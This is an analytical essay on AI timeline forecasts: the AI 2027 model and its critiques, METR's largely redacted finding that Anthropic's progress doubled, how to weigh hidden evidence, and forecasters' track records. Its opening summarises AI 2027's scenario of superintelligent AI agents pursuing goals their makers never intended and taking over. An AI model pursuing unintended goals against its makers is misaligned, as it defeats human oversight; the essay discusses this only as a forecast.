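*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI agents take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027, with goals their makers never intended. The AIs then automate the whole economy within a year or two, and whether humanity survives depends on what governments do. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks.

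The story depends on a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. The authors published a model to show that the date was plausible. The simpler of its two versions worked like this:

1. Start with METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.
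2. Choose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
3. Choose the shape of the trend. The forecasters gave a probability of 40% to 45% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Most of the rest went to a constant doubling time.
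4. Speed up progress as AI starts to help with AI research, from 1.1 times the normal pace at the beginning to 8.5 times (Lifland's median) when the superhuman coder arrives.
5. Add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast, then repeat the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random.

The preferred version was more complicated. It started with when AI would reach a top score on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, and added estimates of the time needed to close several remaining gaps.

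### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal took the model apart. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of doublings takes a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

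The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029, whatever it was at the start. The following table gives the waiting times in months, leaving out steps 4 and 5:

| Each doubling takes | From 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work | From 15 minutes to 10 years of work | From 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 45 | 73 | 206 |
| 5% less than the last | 36 | 51 | 81 |
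| 10% less than the last | 29 | 37 | 45 |

On the 10% curve, shortening the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, delays the superhuman coder by only 16 months. When a Reddit user ran the real code with the 15-nanosecond horizon, the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure affects the forecast much more than the starting horizon does, and the original model treated it as exactly known.

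Past data could not have justified that choice. After one year, the 10% curve is only about a fifth higher than a steady doubling every 4.5 months, which is far too small a difference for METR's measurements to detect. After three years, it is more than 150 times higher. titotal fitted two different curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and found them hard to distinguish. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six such scenarios, all arguably consistent with the data, the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

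titotal also discovered that a chart on the AI 2027 website, with a curve running neatly through METR's results, did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and the chart omitted GPT-2 and GPT-3. Alexander and Kokotajlo had both cited new AI systems that landed near this curve as evidence for their forecast. In the preferred version, the curve that the authors had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the code, which used the forecasters' own guesses.

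### What the corrections changed

The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They apologised for the chart, in which they had since found a coding error. They also fixed step 4, which implied, when run backwards, that AI had slowed research before 2025. That correction alone moved the model's median nine months later. Together, the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones of the team's own moved the simpler version's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

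The team kept the superexponential curve and now thought it deserved more than 45%. Their main argument is that a time horizon compares AI with people. An AI that beat people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if AI ever reaches that point, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This is a good argument about where the curve ends, but it doesn't show when that shift begins. Lifland guessed that it becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, whereas the original curve started speeding up at 15 minutes. He conceded that the original curve was probably too steep at short horizons.

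The team responded that anyone who lowers the initial horizon should also lengthen the initial doubling time, because a less capable AI belongs on an earlier, slower part of the curve. That makes sense, but it makes the forecast depend even more on the doubling time. If the initial doubling time is seven months instead of 4.5, the curve reaches infinity after 70 months instead of 45.

titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions on the basis of a "shoddy toy model". The team replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, even if they never put a number on it. They are right that a rough model is better than an unstated guess. But a model whose date depends mostly on an intuitive choice of curve is still largely a guess, and the website should have said so from the start.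 The team later added a disclaimer.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model in December and put full coding automation three to five years later. Kokotajlo's own median has moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
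| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather keep only its AIs than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

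Some of these revisions followed new measurements, and others were changes of judgement. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues adopted a shorter doubling time after METR tested new models. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut moves the forecast about six months earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon amounts to an automated coder. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

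### The November surprise

Less than three months later, METR reported from inside Anthropic that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Their most aggressive model run, Kokotajlo's from August, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

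The new estimate was also a sharp reversal, putting the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Earlier in the year, the newsletter Second Thoughts had noted that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress as a whole at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

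In the update, all the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Several methods gave results between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Extrapolating the recent rise in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gives late 2027, and staff members' estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. Most of these methods use data from the same company over the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

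The February date comes from a different procedure. Lifland and colleagues kept their existing model and discarded every simulated run that had not reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. This is the correct way to update a model if its structure is right. But even in the most aggressive version, fewer than 4% of the runs remain, and those have unusual inputs. If the structure is wrong, they may be a poor guide to 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later. They investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

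Other curves also fit the new data. In November the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training models to reason, and that no one attributed this to AI doing research. Anthropic's scores show a similar acceleration in late 2025, perhaps because the same one-off gain reached Anthropic later. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the points quite well.

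If Anthropic's gain came from a single improvement in training, its progress in 2027 should continue at roughly the new, steady rate. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the company's progress should keep accelerating. Results from two or three more major models may be enough to show which explanation is right.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepted the direction of the November update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility, but he also called it a clear mistake to give it no meaningful chance. That is a sensible reading because the cause of the speed-up is still in dispute.

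### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must be helping the company's researchers by a factor of about ten. Each step of the calculation relies on an assumption. Cotra took no part in her METR colleagues' investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

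Anthropic's models improve because the company trains them with more computing power and better methods. Cotra assumes that computing power kept growing at its old rate, so better methods account for all of the acceleration. Suppose each source used to provide half of the progress. For the total to double from 1 to 2 while computing power still provides 0.5, methods must provide 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods used to provide two-thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, since AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.

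To estimate how much labour is needed to improve methods faster, she assumes that researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments matter equally. Under a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, output then rises with the square root of labour, so methods that improve two to three times as fast require four to nine times as much labour. The result is sensitive to this assumption. If labour has an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the range becomes roughly six to 16 times as much labour, and at 0.6 it becomes roughly three to six times as much.

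Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Faster progress uses them up sooner, so keeping up a doubled pace for several months takes more labour than reaching it did. This brings her estimate to "maybe" ten times, which she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times, but METR's first trial showed that such self-reports can be very wrong, so the similarity between the two figures is weak evidence.

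A tenfold increase in labour means much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because additional people get in one another's way. Cotra compares tenfold labour to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

The argument is an inference from faster progress to more productive researchers, so it also depends on AI being the cause. If nostalgebraist is right, much of the tenfold gain may not exist. The forecast in her subtitle, that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year, also requires the acceleration to compound.

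### Sooner, or self-sustaining?

Tom Davidson, who calculated the base rates for AGI, thinks readers of METR's report confused two conclusions. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he finds strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, because it is already better at the work and improving faster than he had thought. He finds only moderate evidence for an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating after that point until it produces superintelligence.

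An explosion requires each round of improvement to produce a bigger one, even with no additional computing power. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI lets it find a further 12%, and that this ratio holds. The next gains are 14.4% and 17.3%, and progress accelerates. If the 10% improvement leads to only 8%, the following gains are 6.4% and 5.1%, and the process fades unless something else keeps it going.

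Davidson divides the loop into three stages. First, better AI has to supply more research labour, and he thinks the evidence for this is much stronger than before. Second, the extra labour has to increase total research effort instead of waiting for computing power to run experiments. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing power rules out the strictest versions of this bottleneck argument, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Third, the extra effort has to produce better AI, and he sees a little more reason for confidence in this than he did before. Overall, he writes, it "still could go either way".

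The AI Futures Project's update also uses a simple model of Davidson's, which predicts superintelligence in about a year. That prediction assumes the loop sustains itself, so it can't be evidence that the loop will. But even if the speedup never compounds, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and doubts that society could cope with that.

### What a model earns when reality outruns it

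What happened in November counts against AI 2027, because the project's current model had predicted slower progress and had just given that outcome a probability of less than 4%. The update's subtitle suggests the opposite by announcing that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". If METR's estimate is right, the model's forecast has a log loss of at least 3.2, compared with 0.69 for someone who had said 50%. The outcome counts more heavily against anyone who expected even slower progress. A sceptic who had given it one chance in a thousand would have a log loss of 6.9.

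The original model deserves some credit for its assumption about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. AI Futures Project moved its dates back in December 2025 largely because it lowered that assumption, but the November estimate favours the original one. The estimate doesn't support the curve that reaches infinity, because METR measured the pace of progress at one company and not the shape of the time-horizon trend. It also doesn't excuse the coding errors. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the uncorrected model will have come closer than the corrected one, but only because its mistakes happened to offset another mistake.

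The new forecast has not earned any credit yet. It was built after the surprise, so explaining the surprise doesn't test it. Its prediction of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 does. If that prediction fails and no deliberate slowdown explains the miss, confidence in the new model should fall as much as confidence in the old one did in November.

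## Weighing evidence that only a company can see

The November forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rest largely on the doubled pace of progress reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

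Anyone using the result therefore has to rely on METR, as shareholders rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices. How far to trust METR depends on what it saw and how free it was to report it.

### What METR saw

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

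The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. These were placed on the same timeline as the public models, using the date when most employees could use them. METR's assessment is an outside analysis of measurements that Anthropic supplied. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and did not ask to.

### Twice as fast at what?

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it calls the link to broader abilities uncertain. Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, doesn't mention well-specified tasks in its opening sentence, only further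 down.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

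The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would be a reason to prefer the estimate of 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

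The 80% applies only to the *extra* pace. It doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and progress without AI would run at 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2 / 1.2 = 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. Other plausible inputs give quite different results:

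| Pace compared with before | AI's effect if it caused 80% of the speed-up | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His forecast would be too low by METR's central figures, but about right by those in the top row of the table.

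Most of this help is still AI assisting people. METR reports that AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Other lines through the same points

METR was able to publish a chart of the index scores, so readers could draw their own trend lines. Mowshowitz concedes that if the chart shows only public models, one can argue that the Mythos models brought a single jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. He also says the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. The strongest evidence against a one-off jump therefore comes from scores for models that METR never tried.

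dprkay sees a jump followed by faster growth. On this reading, if Mythos took ten weeks to affect Anthropic's research, the later slope is 1.69 times the earlier one. A line through only the Opus models, which are less capable than the Mythos models, rises by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos line rises by 27 to 29. The two lines can't both continue for long, because Opus would overtake Mythos. dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up partly because Anthropic can now train it on Mythos's output.

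dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The error bars are so big that, as dprkay admits, the true scores might even lie on a single straight line. That would mean no acceleration at all, but the other readings all have Anthropic's models improving faster than they did in 2024 and most of 2025.

### What Anthropic removed

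METR listed the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, they include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would need this evidence to judge whether AI caused the speed-up and whether it will continue.

Some of what Anthropic removed does not support METR's conclusion. As dprkay noticed, one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation is a factor other than AI, and that factor is redacted in the published text. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so readers might still have disagreed if all of it had been published.

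Redaction on this scale is unusual for METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, flags any redacted information that mattered to the conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. They drew only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen far more information that a competitor would want.

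Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already explained that the company would show commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training, to evaluators instead of publishing it. The reason is believable, but a company with weak evidence could give the same one, so readers can infer little about the hidden evidence from the redactions themselves.

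On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK parliamentary committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment and asked for the basis of the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

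That concession is more credible than most company statements because it doesn't help the company. The refusal is harder to justify, because letting a few legislators read a document in confidence would pose much less commercial risk than publishing it, and White's letter does not discuss that option. In the US, Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

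### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offers a rare chance to compare what a company told the public with what it wrote in private. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

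The public sentence gave Anthropic's best guess but not its uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is just below two, and probably a little high, should still think there is a substantial chance that the true figure is above two. A reader who saw only "not yet" would have put that chance much lower.

Anthropic's August wording may still have been true. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR's headline figure compares recent progress with an earlier period. METR's November figures imply that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which is below two. The measures aren't identical, but the 1.7 estimate is a reason not to treat the August wording as a proven understatement.

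The wording mattered because Anthropic judges its models against safety thresholds it set itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been passed.

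### Who chose METR, and who gains

Anthropic invited METR in and did not pay for the work, but it gave METR free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. Donations fund METR, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR therefore depends on AI companies for access rather than money, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

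Two months before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unqualified no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. One member of the assessment team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

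Gyges is right that METR can't restrain Anthropic, which can end METR's access at any time. But readers of the assessment only need METR to report truthfully what it saw, and its record on that is good. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report but called the evidence for it inadequate, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In November, it disclosed the redactions and its own team's disagreement. Mowshowitz also says METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they went looking for it.

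METR also reported that Anthropic dropped a planned check, partway through the review, on how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check wasn't about the speed of progress, but dropping it shows that Anthropic controlled the scope of the review. METR read the redacted evidence before reaching its conclusions, so the redactions can't have misled it, though gaps in what Anthropic handed over could have.

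Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low figure. It was planning to list on the stock market later in November, in what Chan and Huamani said could be the biggest share offering ever, and investors tend to like fast progress. A high figure also supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. But it could also put the company over its own safety threshold and give legislators a reason to act. The lower number probably suited Anthropic better in August, and the higher one may have suited it better in November. A reader who allowed only for hype would have misread the August report, in which the public wording was the more modest.

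### How far a hidden finding should move a reader

A likelihood ratio can account for doubts about the assessor. Consider the claim that Anthropic's models are improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before. Suppose an honest and competent assessor would have a 70% chance of reporting "about twice" if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 7, and a reader who started at 50% should move to 88%.

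Now add a chance, *c*, that the process was compromised and would have produced the same finding whatever the truth. The ratio becomes:

(0.7(1 − *c*) + *c*) / (0.1(1 − *c*) + *c*)

| Chance that the finding was bound to appear | Likelihood ratio | A starting probability of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 88% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 79% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 68% |

These inputs are illustrative, but the formula limits the likelihood ratio whatever their values. Even if the claim is false, the finding appears with a probability of at least *c*, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*c*. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the process was compromised should raise the odds of the claim at most tenfold, however decisive the hidden evidence may be. Published evidence can escape this limit because readers can check it.

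A *c* well below 30% seems fair for METR's assessment, given that METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. An honest mistake is a bigger danger, because METR and Anthropic's staff were interpreting the same company's data.

An executive's bare assertion deserves much less weight. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an executive would announce that progress had doubled if it had, and a 70% chance if it hadn't. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, which moves a reader who thought a doubling was 50% likely to 56%. The executive may know more than METR does, but readers can't tell what evidence the announcement is based on, and nobody outside the company has examined it.

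Some executives' forecasts are easier to evaluate because they rely on public information. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, and said that the estimate came from public information. Readers can therefore examine the same material and disagree, and they have no reason to give the forecast extra weight for secrets that Clark might know as a founder of the company.

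### What disclosure would settle

Anthropic could remove much of the doubt without publishing its methods. It could let METR, or an evaluator that someone else chose, run the unreleased models on fresh questions to show whether the scores behind the 1.9 are sound. A second assessor could also read the unredacted text and state publicly whether METR's conclusions follow from it. An obvious candidate would be the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. Its agreement would lower *c* because Anthropic would not have picked it for this job.

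Outsiders could also test Anthropic's forecasts. METR saw the company's predictions of how a future model would score, which are now redacted. Anthropic could deposit them with a third party, to be opened once the model exists. If they turned out accurate, outsiders would have good reason to trust the company's hidden measurements. The other redacted details should also lose commercial value as the methods age, so Anthropic could commit to releasing them after a year or two.

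AI's share of the speed-up will probably stay in dispute the longest. The estimates of algorithmic progress and the unnamed non-AI factor would help outsiders judge it, but METR and Anthropic's researchers had access to both and were still unsure.

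## What the track records of forecasters show

Readers who can't see a forecaster's evidence can still check how that person's earlier forecasts turned out. Kokotajlo's reputation, for example, owes a lot to "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened earlier, in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The post was impressive, but people still talk about it because it did well, and this selection effect can make almost any group of forecasters look good.

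### How to read a record

A proper track record includes every forecast, so someone has to keep the list from the start. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a much worse result, with one hit among the five claims settled by September. But its anonymous editors picked "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be extreme.

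Neither list gives probabilities, so they can't show whether anyone was well calibrated. Being right 48% of the time is excellent if the events seemed 20% likely, but poor if they seemed 80% likely.

The record should also be compared with the results of a simple rule, such as predicting that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. A forecaster who can't beat those rules may know a great deal about AI but hasn't shown skill at prediction. Finally, ten correct forecasts may amount to only one success if they all depended on the same thing, such as language models improving quickly.

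### Forecasts before ChatGPT

The poor reputation of the oldest AI forecasts is mostly deserved. For a study published in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. If people give the same number of years decade after decade, their predictions probably don't reflect much evidence about AI. This is a good reason to distrust a date given without supporting evidence, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is far away now. Sarma and colleagues regard the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes as a basic weakness of the field.

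Short-range forecasts are easier to score. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) reports that 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that could be due to chance. About 70% of the final predictions were better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers. But the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type (higher is better), which suggests that AI was a hard subject or that these were hard questions.

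The best-known miss came from a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. One question concerned MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was about 50%, a result they had considered very unlikely. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, but overestimated progress on making image-recognition systems resistant to tampering. Later forecasts, for June 2023, were much closer.

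### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, along with many smaller questions that would settle sooner. It has now scored 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

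| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four events would happen, but that figure is right only if the events had separate causes. Faster progress in language models could have caused all four, in which case the chance could be as high as the lowest of the four probabilities, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters were still badly wrong, but they probably made one large mistake rather than four.

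The same people were too optimistic about green technology. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated by a factor of at least 30 how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. So forecasters do not generally underestimate the pace of change.

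Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individually they did not beat predicting no change or simply extending the trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

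The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term danger to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about existential risk. A record of benchmark forecasts cannot show whether the estimates in surveys such as its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) are sensible. In that survey, the median expert gives a 1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid, and a 0.08% chance if it is slow.

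### Yearly surveys and the expert panel

At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. They were an unusual group: mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
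|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

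The group forecast benchmark results well. Its forecasts were too low on two benchmarks and too high on one, and people with long timelines did about as well as people with short ones. Its largest error was on AI revenue, which even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated by half. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

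The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has recently been too cautious again. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

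Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean that horizons doubled about every seven months. This was METR's original long-run rate, but horizons had recently been growing about twice as fast. The panel seems to have expected progress to slow to its earlier rate. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours only in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028.

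Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI and careers, made a similar mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. The score had reached 94% by September 2026.

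Forecasters' largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million award each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, and in November Alpöge used Claude models to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

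He has argued publicly for AGI by 2030 and benefits from a finding that others were too cautious, so he is not a neutral judge. But he publishes his own misses, including a revenue forecast for 2026 that may be too high.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

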